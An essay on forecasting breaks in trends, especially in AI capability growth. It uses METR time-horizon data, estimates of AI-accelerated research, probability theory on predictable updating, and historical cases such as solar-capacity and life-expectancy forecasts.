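A long-run trend of seven-month doublings can therefore include flat stretches of a year and a half. A sceptic who expects no progress in 2027 and a defender who expects the trend to hold until 2035 could both be right.

A theorem in the Wharton paper leads to a similar result. Ge and colleagues multiply k sigmoids, spaced evenly in time, and prove that the product first grows like eᵏˣ, where x is time, then ever more slowly, and finally levels off. In effect, each driver's sigmoid lowers the exponent by one when it levels off, so with five drivers the growth rate falls from 5 to 4 and so on down to 0. If all the drivers had been present from the start, growth would have slowed at every step, and people would never have seen a straight line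 on a logarithmic chart, let alone an acceleration. The defenders therefore need new drivers to keep arriving.

The critic offered the AI winters, when funding and interest collapsed (roughly 1974–80 and 1987–2000), as examples of long flat stretches. Someone answered that the winters are hard to see on a chart of how well computers played chess. Both may be right, because funding can collapse while faster chips keep improving chess programs.

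We can look for flat stretches in the time horizons that Understanding AI lists. The figure for GPT-5 is higher than its earlier one because it comes from METR's later task suite.

| From | To | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 (30 seconds) | GPT-4, March 2023 (4 minutes) | 8 times | 4 months |
| GPT-4 | o1, December 2024 (40 minutes) | 10 times | 6 months |
| o1 | GPT-5, August 2025 (3 hours) | 4.5 times | 4 months |
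| GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 (12 hours) | 4 times | 3 months |

The horizon grew most slowly between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, as the stacked view predicts. Even then, it doubled about every six months. The individual estimates are rough, and a record with one or two changes in what drove the trend can't show how long the next change will take. Still, the record gives the defenders some reason to expect growth to slow for a while rather than stop if reasoning stops producing gains.

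### Forecasts of a speed-up

People who forecast an upward break need the same kind of argument. They have to name something that will push growth above its old rate, explain why it will be strong enough by the stated date, and show that no obstacle will cancel it. The usual candidate is AI research done by AI systems, which could produce better systems that do still better research.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, examines the extreme version, in which AI quickly becomes orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and stresses how much growth this requires. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18. Evidence that AI is improving fast now doesn't show that it will keep accelerating through so many doublings. Thorstad thinks that the more unusual a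 claim is, the stronger the evidence it needs.

He also compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easy fish go first. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014 research on computer chips became 18 times less productive.

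The chip example also supports the other side. Chip capacity kept doubling on schedule in those decades because companies added enough labour and money to make up for falling research productivity. Thorstad thinks this can't go on. But if AI systems do the research, the supply of researchers can grow much faster than it did for chips. Diminishing returns alone don't determine whether progress slows down, holds steady or speeds up, because research effort might grow faster than ideas get harder to find.

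In September 2026 Naam tried to measure this. He estimated that the self-improvement loop would need to be about 5 to 10 times its current strength to sustain itself. He based some of his doubts on OpenAI's figures for real research tasks, where agents succeeded without help 86% of the time on tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. He also pointed out that Anthropic reported that AI systems collaborated on or led more than 90% of its research tasks but completed none autonomously.

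A simple model shows what Naam's estimate would mean for the pace of progress. Let g₀ be the pace without any help from AI, g the actual pace, and L the strength of the loop, meaning the share of any progress that comes back as further progress through better research. Then

g = g₀ + L × g, and therefore g = g₀ / (1 − L)

The loop sustains itself when L reaches 1. If the loop must become 5 to 10 times stronger to reach that point, L is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI should be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.11 to 1.25.

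METR gave a higher estimate in its November report. After about 11 weeks with Anthropic's data and staff, it concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, as Infobae reports, but thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

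| Overall speed-up | AI's part of it, at 80% | Implied loop strength L |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.23 times | 0.19 |
| 2 times | 1.74 times | 0.43 |
| 3 times | 2.41 times | 0.58 |

AI's part is the overall figure raised to the power 0.8, because speed-ups from separate causes multiply. METR's central estimate implies a loop at least twice as strong as Naam's, but its low end falls inside his range, and even its high end is well below 1. But the model treats L as fixed, while people who expect an intelligence explosion think L will rise as AI systems take over more of the research. We can't tell whether they are right from one estimate of the present pace.

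The estimate also rests on uneven evidence. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's employees reported that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier. METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and speeding up one employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The benchmark scores are firmer, but they favour tasks that a computer can easily check. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions. He defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details are commercially sensitive and that rivals could learn from them how to go faster. The public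 therefore has to forecast without most of this information.

An upward break is also hard to measure when it is recent. In spring 2026, Anthropic's benchmark index jumped with Claude Mythos Preview. *Over eight months of progress in two* finds that progress had become 1.86 times as fast if the break came at Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times as fast if it came one model later, at Opus 4.6. With so few systems after the break, each one can change the slope a great deal. The post converted the jump into a time horizon of 87 hours at 50% success. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, used the same index to estimate about 40 hours at 50% success and 6 hours at 80%. METR's tasks were too short to check either 50% figure, but at 80% it measured about three hours, half of Todd's estimate.

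### The November update

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast that relied on it. They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. By then, roughly, a company would rather keep its AI systems and dismiss all its human researchers than have the best human team in the world without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose timelines were the shortest in the group, had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

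They read METR's figures as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI and extended several series from there.

| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent rise in AI's research taste, its skill at judging what is worth trying | July or September 2027 |
| Extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI carries out | late 2027 |
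| Keeping only those runs of their older model that reach a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them draw on what Anthropic and its staff report about one company over about a year. An error in those reports would affect several of the methods together.

The last method has a different problem, because METR's estimate is evidence against the model it uses. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the older model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November 2026. The world may be following one of the model's rare fast runs, but the model may also be wrong, or METR's estimate may be too high. A forecaster who began 90% confident in the model, and who thought the alternatives would make an estimate like METR's 40% likely, should be only about 47%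 confident in the model after seeing the estimate. The model's February 2027 date then applies to less than half of her probability. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons why the model had failed and reached no strong conclusion.

If the true overall speed-up is 1.3, much of the surprise disappears. AI would then account for a factor of about 1.23, within the 1.15 to 1.3 range that Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

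The forecast is still better than a bare extrapolation because it names a mechanism that METR found some evidence for, and because it came out before the event with checkable dates. Its weakest part is the assumption that there will be no obstacles, since METR had little confidence in its own finding that there were no major bottlenecks.

### Slowdowns that people choose

The November forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* recounts. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

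Like the train passenger who knows about the engineering works ahead, someone who expects such a slowdown can accept every technical claim the optimists make. Her evidence has to come from politics and business, so an argument about algorithms can't refute her forecast.

She can also say "probably in 2027, if nobody slows down" and "probably not in 2027" without contradicting herself. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody slows down, a 10% chance if someone does, and a 30% chance that someone will. Her overall probability for 2027 is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%.

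A pause doesn't always break a trend. If all developers stopped for a month and then resumed four-month doublings, horizons would stay about 16% below the old trend line but grow at the same rate as before. If only one company stopped, a rival a few months behind could take the lead, and the frontier would barely slow down. Companies may also delay releases while continuing research internally. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so a chart of public models could have gone flat over those months while the company's progress sped up.

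A forecaster who predicts a break because of a pause therefore has to say which developers will stop, what they will stop doing, and for how long. Forecasters who assume no substantial slowdown must likewise say now how long a pause, and by how many companies, would count as one. Otherwise, if a few companies pause for a few weeks and 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, these forecasters could claim that their condition had failed.

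## When forecasts of a break keep moving later

When a trend outlasts the year a forecaster expected it to end, she usually names a later one. A forecaster with coherent probabilities will move her date back every year, because another year without a break is evidence about when the break will come. So a few delays don't by themselves show that a forecaster has no real forecast and simply dislikes the trend, although critics tend to say so and are sometimes right.

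### The average of later opinions

Suppose a forecaster will find out next month whether a chipmaker has postponed a new factory, which she thinks is 25% likely. If it has, she will put the chance of a break in the trend next year at 60%. If it hasn't, she will put it at 20%. Her probability today should then be

0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%

By the martingale property, a forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. If she expected her probability next month to average 40%, she would already have grounds for saying 40% today.

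She can still predict which way her forecast will probably move. Three times out of four it will fall from 30% to 20%, and one time in four it will rise to 60%. The average stays at 30% because the rise is three times as large as the fall. A steady drift in one direction therefore doesn't show that a forecaster is slow. Some people think it does, because they expect good forecasts to move up and down at random, but that would follow only if rises and falls had to be equally large.

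### Trusting one's later self

In 1984 van Fraassen proposed a related principle called Reflection. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, writes it as

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r

where Cr₀ is a person's degree of belief now and Cr₁ is her degree of belief at some later time. On the supposition that she will be 70% confident of a break in January, she should be 70% confident of it today. Someone who obeys Reflection treats her later self as an expert, and the martingale property follows. Van Fraassen defended the principle with a Dutch book in which the person makes some of her bets now and others later.

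David Christensen gave a well-known counterexample to Reflection. An imaginary drug, LSQ, makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If someone is certain that she will have taken it by this evening, Reflection requires her to have that confidence now. Van Fraassen (1995) observed that most of the critics' examples resemble the story of Ulysses, because they concern people who foresee a time when their judgement will fail.

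Forecasters can be in a milder version of this position. An analyst about to join an AI company may expect her colleagues' enthusiasm to influence her, but this gives her no reason to be more enthusiastic today.

Briggs keeps a qualified version of Reflection, which a person has to obey only if she is certain that she will learn nothing false and will respond to what she learns as her present probabilities require. Nobody is quite certain of that, but someone who is nearly certain should come close to obeying. Briggs also argues that a person who violates Reflection because she distrusts her later judgement shows self-doubt, which is a less serious fault than incoherence. A forecaster who expects her probability to rise on average should therefore either raise it now or explain what will go wrong with her judgement.

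### How much more worried a person can expect to become

In 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied these rules to his own opinions in the essay "Predictable updating about AI risk". He had noticed that many people became much more worried about AI whenever a new model came out. That makes sense for people who didn't expect the model to be so good, but less sense for those who had seen the trend and expected roughly what they got.

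Carlsmith thought he had made this mistake himself. In a 2021 report he gave a 65% chance that people would build certain kinds of advanced AI by 2070, and a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from such systems by then. These numbers implied a risk of about 8% if the systems were built. But when he imagined facing machines that could outdo people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be more frightened than an 8% risk would justify. Soon afterwards he more than doubled his 5% estimate.

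He gives a simple limit on such changes. A forecaster should see at most a 1/x chance that her probability for something will later be x times as high. If she is at 1%, she should see at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 2%, and at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%. If she saw a 30% chance of reaching 10%, those cases alone would contribute 3% to her average future probability, which is already more than her current 1%.

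The limit allows some predictable worry. In an example that Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace, a person in a boat is 80% sure there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after a mile will tell her so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill her, so her risk of death is 8%. She is 80% sure she will see no sign and raise her estimate to 10%, although she thinks she will probably survive. But if she passes where the sign would be and suddenly feels that her chance of dying is 50%, she has either learned something new about the waterfall or misjudged it earlier.

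The same test applies to people who expect a trend to stop. Suppose a sceptic gives a 2% chance that time horizons will keep doubling every four months through 2028. She says one more year on trend would raise her estimate to 10%, and she thinks such a year is 40% likely. Her 2% is then too low, because her other two estimates imply a chance of at least 4% (40% of 10%).

The martingale property also limits how often a forecaster should expect her forecast to move up and down. From 20%, it has at most a two-thirds chance of reaching 30%. From 30%, it has at most a seven-eighths chance of falling back to 20%, because her probability for the opposite outcome would have to rise from 70% to 80%. The chance of ten such round trips is less than 0.5%, so a forecaster whose probability swings this way with each month's news is probably reacting to noise.

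Carlsmith warns against using these rules to defend an old estimate. If someone's estimate has moved much further than she should have expected, her earlier one may have been bad. She should admit this and keep the better estimate, even though it makes her look inconsistent.

### A date that recedes by a year each year

With her 10% risk of a break each year, the hazard forecaster starts with an expected date of year 10, the average of all the possible break dates. If the trend survives the first year, she faces the same risks again from a starting point one year later, so her expected date becomes year 11. If the trend breaks in the first year, the date turns out to be year 1. The average is

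0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 1 = 10

She knows from the start that her expected date will probably move later, but the average of the dates she might come to expect is still year 10. The table shows what happens while the trend survives.

| Years survived | Expected year of the break | Chance of a break by the end of year 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 52.2% |
| 1 | 11 | 46.9% |
| 2 | 12 | 41.0% |
| 4 | 14 | 27.1% |
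| 6 | 16 | 10.0% |
| 7 | 17 | 0% |

After seven years she has moved her expected date later seven times, and each time she has also lowered her probability of a break by year 7. There was a 48% chance of exactly this history, and she never departed from her original probabilities. Someone who looked only at the revisions might still think she had been slow to accept the trend.

A forecaster who relies on Lindy's law moves her date even faster. When a trend is seven years old, her median for its end is age 14. If it survives another year, her median moves to age 16. This is also coherent. At age seven, she gives the trend a seven-eighths chance of surviving another year and a 50% chance of reaching age 14. If it survives the year, its chance of reaching age 14 rises to 57%. This is consistent with her original estimate because seven-eighths of 57% is 50%.

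A forecaster with a firm deadline should move her expected date later more slowly. Suppose she is certain that a trend will break within five years and thinks each year equally likely. Her expected date is year 3 at first and year 3.5 after one year without a break. If the trend continues past the fifth year, she can't just add another year, because one of the premises behind the deadline was false. If growth continues into 2028, someone who said it had to stop in 2027 because developers would run out of money should explain where the money came from.

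### Seven wrong forecasts

Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of a break at 50% every year. Her expected date is always the second year from now, so it moves later at the same rate as the hazard forecaster's. Her probabilities are also coherent and have the martingale property. But after seven years without a break, the two have very different forecasting records.

If the chance of a break is 50% each year, as the sceptic forecast, the chance of seven years without one is 1 in 128, or 0.8%. At the hazard forecaster's 10% a year, it is 47.8%, about 61 times as high. Someone who began by thinking the sceptic ten times as likely to be right should, after seven years without a break, think the hazard forecaster about six times as likely to be right.

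The sceptic went wrong by being certain of the yearly risk of a break. If she had started by giving equal odds to a 10% risk and a 50% risk, she would have forecast a 30% chance of a break in the first year. After seven years without one, her forecast for the eighth would be 10.6%. A forecaster who keeps moving her date later but never lowers her estimate of the yearly risk isn't learning from the years without a break.

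Critics can also overcount failures by treating overlapping forecasts as independent. Suppose an analyst says every January that there is an 80% chance of a break within five years. After seven years without one, three of her forecasts have failed. If the 80% was right and the forecasts were independent, the chance of all three failing would be 0.8%. But they cover mostly the same years. If the chance of a break is the same each year and comes to 80% over five years, the chance of seven years without one is 10.5%. Her record is poor, but it's far from conclusive evidence that 80% was too high.

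Someone who was certain that the trend would break in 2026 and now says 2027 is in a worse position. She had given no probability to any later year, so she could not have reached her new forecast from the old one.

### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other percentages. Calibration is only part of being a good forecaster. Someone who gives every day the same chance of rain, equal to the long-run average, will be calibrated, but their forecasts won't show which days are more likely to be rainy.

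The statistician Philip Dawid (1982) proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that coherent forecasters must expect to be well calibrated if they learn the result of each forecast before making the next. They must assign a 100% probability to their forecasts matching the frequencies in the long run.

Suppose that every evening a weather forecaster names a temperature that she thinks the next day's maximum has a 50% chance of exceeding. Over many days, the maximum exceeds her figure 80% of the time. Anyone else would conclude that she guesses too low. But she made each forecast knowing all the earlier results and still thought the chance was 50%, so by her own probabilities the record is like a long run of coin tosses that happened to land mostly heads. If she starts adding a few degrees to correct for her past errors, she departs from the probabilities she began with. Dawid thought this damaged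 the theory of coherence, because no sensible forecaster is so sure of herself.

The sceptic with her fixed 50% is in this position, and to stay coherent she must attribute seven wrong forecasts to bad luck. A forecaster can avoid this by including doubt about the hazard in her probabilities from the start. Dawid's example is a forecaster who treats every long-run frequency as equally likely, which leads to Laplace's rule. As results accumulate, her forecasts approach the observed frequency, so she doesn't need to correct them separately.

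She can still be wrong in ways her starting assumptions leave out, for example if breaks in different trends tend to happen at the same time. *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* addresses Dawid's question of whether it is rational to be certain of one's own calibration. It shows that any forecasting method is badly calibrated on most of the sequences it could be applied to, in one mathematical sense of "most".

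### Revisions that other people can predict

Outsiders can't see what a forecaster expected to believe, but they can compare her published forecasts. In *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1987) looked at series of forecasts of the same event, such as the oil price at a certain date, and tested whether each revision helped to predict the next. It shouldn't if forecasters use all the information they have. He examined forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In 50 of 51 tests, revisions tended to go in the same direction as earlier ones.

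The Bank of England's *Rational expectations and fixed event forecasts* uses the kind of data this requires. For each of seven dates, respondents forecast the annual inflation rate every month for two years, typically giving 23 forecasts. Researchers can test whether revisions predict later revisions and whether they predict the final errors.

One explanation for the pattern is that forecasters don't like to look inconsistent. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984), in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, studied about 1,200 forecast revisions from 1978 to 1982, covering four major forecasters and their consensus. News entered the forecasts slowly, as it would if the forecasters were avoiding large, rapid changes. For example, an analyst who has published a 20% chance of a recession and now privately thinks it is 40% might avoid an embarrassing jump by publishing 30% this month,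 35% the next and 37.5% the month after. Her forecasts would then be inconsistent over time, because anyone who noticed the habit could predict her next revision.

An average of several forecasts can drift even when none of the forecasters is slow to respond to news. If news reaches some of them in March and others in June, the average will move in the same direction for several months, although each forecaster changes her mind only once.

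The test can also mislead if someone applies it only to trends that haven't ended. The hazard forecaster moves her expected date one year later after each year the trend survives, and nine years earlier when the break comes. A sample of ongoing trends includes only the one-year revisions.

### Solar power

The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, produced the most famous example in solar forecasting of a predicted break that kept moving later. In 2009 it projected 244 gigawatts of solar capacity worldwide by 2030, but the world passed that figure in 2016 and had about 1,400 gigawatts by the end of 2023. Capacity was roughly 23 gigawatts in 2009, so the projection implied growth of about 12% a year, while actual growth to 2023 was about 34% a year. Greenpeace's 2009 forecast of 921 gigawatts by 2030, which seemed extremely optimistic, was also too low.

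The agency raised its figures in later editions, but for years it kept projecting that annual installations would stay close to their latest level. The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra drew the successive projections on one chart, where they appear as nearly flat lines branching off a steep curve. In each edition, the agency accepted the growth so far and expected it to stop soon after.

Skewed risks excuse the hazard forecaster, but they don't explain this record well. Her revisions are small compared with the fall she expects if the trend breaks, whereas the agency had to raise its figures several times over. By about 2014, a reader could have predicted that the solar forecast in the next edition would be higher than in the last.

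The agency defends itself by saying that it publishes scenarios, not forecasts. Its main scenario projected what would happen under policies that governments had already adopted or announced. That is a good answer to a charge of contradiction, but governments and investors wanted to know what would actually happen, and they could see that countries kept adopting new policies in favour of solar power. Ten editions with the same flaw are also weaker evidence than ten separate failures would be, because the agency reused its methods and assumptions from one edition to the next.

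### The limits to life expectancy

In *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (2002), Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel collected a longer series of proposed limits that were later exceeded. For each year since 1840, they took women's life expectancy in the country where it was highest. This maximum rose steadily by about 2.4 years per decade, from about 45 years in Sweden to almost 85 in Japan.

Throughout that rise, experts proposed limits to life expectancy. In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin calculated that it could not exceed 64.75 years, unaware that the life expectancy of non-Māori women in New Zealand already had. In 1990 S. Jay Olshansky and his co-authors argued that life expectancy at birth was unlikely to exceed 85, but for Japanese women it passed 85 in 2002. Oeppen and Vaupel found that populations exceeded the proposed limits an average of five years after publication. Similarly,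 the United Nations projected that birth rates would recover in countries where they had fallen very low, but the expected recoveries repeatedly failed to occur.

Oeppen and Vaupel noted that if record life expectancy kept rising at the same pace, it would reach 100 in about sixty years. The pace has since slowed. Japanese women's life expectancy rose by less than three years between 2000 and 2019, or about 1.5 years per decade. At the old pace it would have reached about 89 by 2019, but it was 87.4.

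In 2024 Olshansky and his co-authors reported a similar slowing between 1990 and 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, and in Hong Kong and the United States. They concluded that unless medicine can slow ageing itself, no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100. Their data end before the pandemic, so Covid can't explain the slowdown.

These later findings don't show that the earlier ceilings were right. Dublin was wrong by more than twenty years, and a slowdown ninety years later doesn't make his forecast more accurate. Olshansky's limit of 85 was more accurate, at least for men and women together, since Japan's combined life expectancy was still just under 85 in 2019. But a forecast of slower gains would have been safer than a limit, because Japanese life expectancy kept rising after the gains slowed.

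Researchers also disagree about the limits of maximum human lifespan, as distinct from life expectancy. According to *Probabilistic forecasting of maximum human lifespan by 2100 using Bayesian population projections*, some researchers infer from the flattening gains in life expectancy that the maximum age won't rise much either. Others point out that death rates among people in their 80s and 90s have fallen significantly. A forecaster could therefore expect average lifespans to level off while the record for the oldest person keeps rising.

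Someone who has seen many predicted ceilings fail can reasonably give less weight to the next one, but she shouldn't conclude that the trend will never slow. The slowdown had probably begun by 2002, when the list of failures was most impressive.

### Forecasts of AI progress

In 2018 OpenAI reported that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. Some people calculated that at this rate a single run would cost about a trillion dollars by 2025, and concluded that an AI winter would follow unless human-level AI came first. Later estimates put the doubling time at 6 to 10 months. The forecasters were right that spending couldn't keep up with the faster rate, but AI progress didn't require it to.

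Other forecasts from those years erred in the opposite direction or were roughly accurate. Between 2017 and 2022, many companies promised fully self-driving cars much sooner than they could deliver them. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked 352 AI researchers' predictions about 32 milestones roughly six years after they made them, and judged that overall the researchers had got the pace about right.

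Forecasts since 2025 have mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. When Todd scored them in October 2026, he found that superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, had underestimated it most. AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Most of what the company heads predicted within six months took between six and eighteen months.

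The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI wouldn't solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. In September 2026, an AI system seemed to have solved one, though mathematicians have yet to validate the proof. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

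His FrontierMath forecast of 32% was also far too low. AI systems reached 94% by September, close to the 97% he had forecast for 2030. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, but AI systems had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. By choosing a rate between the old trend and the faster one, he had in effect forecast a partial slowdown.

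By his own count, three of his five formal forecasts were within the range he gave and the other two were too slow. This is weak evidence about his calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who made five independent forecasts with 80% ranges would have a 26% chance of missing at least two. Some of the three he counted as successes also weren't due yet, such as his forecast for METR's time horizon at the end of 2026.

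Both misses also depended on whether the faster pace would last. Suppose someone answers five questions by choosing the midpoint between the two trends. If the faster trend continues, she will probably be too low on all five, and if the slower one returns, she will be too high on all five. If the questions were unrelated, the chance of all five errors being in the same direction would be 1 in 16. Here it is nearly certain in advance, so five errors are about as much evidence as one.

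Statisticians have a formula for this. If the errors in n forecasts have an average correlation of ρ, they carry as much information about the forecaster's usual bias as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.8, five forecasts are worth about 1.2. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty are worth about 1.9, and no number of further questions of the same kind could bring the total above 2.

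Todd made his formal forecasts in August 2025, before he could learn from any of the results, so Dawid's theorem doesn't apply to them. Kadane and Lichtenstein explain in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (1982) that without such feedback, a coherent person expects to be calibrated on a set of similar questions only if she considers them independent. A forecaster who knows that her answers all depend on one trend should expect to do very well or very badly on the whole set.

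Even when a forecaster's errors are correlated, their size still counts against her. If she gave the faster trend an even chance, her ranges should have been wide enough to include its results, even if her median was halfway between the two trends. Both of Todd's misses fell outside his ranges, which suggests that the ranges were too narrow or that he had misjudged where the faster trend led. He says he misjudged how benchmark scores rise, and that his forecasts improved after he corrected this at the end of 2025.

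In another set of forecasts, whether the forecasters look excellent or consistently too low depends on which questions you check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey that asked for predictions of benchmark scores at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median was 60% and the result was 72.6%. On Cybench, which tests hacking skills, the median was 20 percentage points too low.

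A better check on a forecaster would include questions whose outcomes have different causes. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. The timing of those effects depends on how quickly companies adopt AI as well as how quickly it improves, so this forecast adds more to his record than one about another mathematics test would.

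## Checking sets of AI forecasts against one another

A forecaster needs years to build a track record, but anyone can compare her answers to related questions on the day she gives them. This requires no knowledge of AI, because the only thing to check is whether all the answers could come from one coherent set of probabilities.

| Check | What coherence requires | Answers that fail |
|---|---|---|
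| Later dates | An event is at least as likely by a later date as by an earlier one | 40% for a 100-hour time horizon by 2028, 35% by 2029 |
| Lower thresholds | Passing a low threshold is at least as likely as passing a higher one | 30% for a horizon above 16 hours, 40% for one above 32 hours |
| Conditional forecasts | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B if A) | 50% that spending doubles, 50% for on-trend progress if it does, 40% for both |
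| Averages over cases | P(B) = P(A) × P(B if A) + P(not A) × P(B if not A) | 60% for on-trend progress if spending doubles, 30% if it doesn't, 20% overall |
| Equivalent wordings | Two descriptions of one event get the same probability | 70% for "the trend holds through 2028", 50% for "no break before 2029" |

The average forecasts of METR's staff pass the threshold check. *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, a page on a prediction market, quotes a rough poll of them about the 50% time horizon at the end of 2026. On average they gave 68% to a figure above 16 hours and 29% to one above 32 hours. Twelve people answered one question and ten the other, so a failure wouldn't have shown that any individual was incoherent. Both probabilities are also conditional on METR still reporting a comparable number. Someone who accepts the 68% but thinks that condition only 70% likely to hold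 should give about 48% to METR reporting a figure above 16 hours.

People often drop the condition when they repeat a conditional forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel saw an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The experts then gave dates on the assumption that this happens.

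| Date | Chance by then, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

An expert with these numbers thinks AGI will probably not arrive by 2050, and her overall median falls in the late 2050s. The institute's heading, however, gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050".

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contains figures that suit the averaging check. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. For scenarios in which AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects, estimates rose to 18%. This is presumably the superforecasters' figure, since the experts' median was already above 18%. A superforecaster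 who gives both the 8% and 18% estimates can give those scenarios at most a 44% chance. With any higher chance, her overall estimate would have to exceed 8%, even if she thought such progress impossible in every other scenario.

### A slowdown hidden in two answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included two questions about METR's 80% time horizon. One was how long the best horizon would be by the end of 2026. The other was when an AI model would achieve 80% success on software tasks that take human experts 8 hours or more. When the survey launched, the best horizon was 1.5 hours.

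The experts' answers to both questions imply a growth rate, though neither question mentions one. Their median for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours is 1.18 doublings, and 8.4 months remained, so the horizon would double about every 7 months. Their median date for 8-hour tasks was 2030. Growth from 3.4 to 8 hours is another 1.23 doublings, which would take 36 months if 2030 means the start of the year and 48 months if it means the end.

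| Group | Median for end of 2026 | Implied doubling time in 2026 | Median year for 8-hour tasks | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7 months | 2030 | 29–39 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 7 months | 2028 | 10–20 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 8 months | 2037 | 85–93 months |

With a doubling time of 4.2 months, close to recent estimates, the horizon would have reached about 6 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours by late February 2027. The experts' figures imply an immediate return to the pace of 2019–2025, then growth at about a quarter of that pace or less. If they had expected seven-month doublings to continue, they would have put the 8-hour mark in September 2027.

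The first half of this went wrong almost at once, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Growth from there to 3.4 hours in December would mean a doubling time of nearly five years. The survey closed on 11 May, so most panelists had probably answered before METR's update.

The experts' median forecasts don't violate the rules of probability, since a quantity can grow quickly for eight months and slowly for the next four years. But anyone who accepts both forecasts is predicting that growth will slow sharply from 2027, and needs a reason to expect that.

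### Did anyone on the panel forecast it?

A panel's median forecasts can look incoherent even when every member's forecasts are coherent, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on another. Suppose three panelists each estimate the chance that spending on AI keeps growing, the chance that the horizon reaches 8 hours by 2028 if spending does keep growing, and the chance of both.

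| Panelist | Spending grows | 8 hours, if spending grows | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Ben | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Chloe | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Panel median | 90% | 90% | 18% |

Each row of individual answers multiplies out correctly. The medians don't, because 90% of 90% is 81%.

This excuse is weaker for the slowdown. If every panelist had expected the horizon to keep doubling at a steady rate, even if they disagreed about the rate, the panelist with the middle rate would have given both the middle figure for December and the middle date for 8-hour tasks. The panel's median date would then have been September 2027. A median of 2030 therefore means that many panelists expected growth to slow, or at least answered as if they did. The same reasoning applies to one person who is sure that the rate is steady but unsure what it is.

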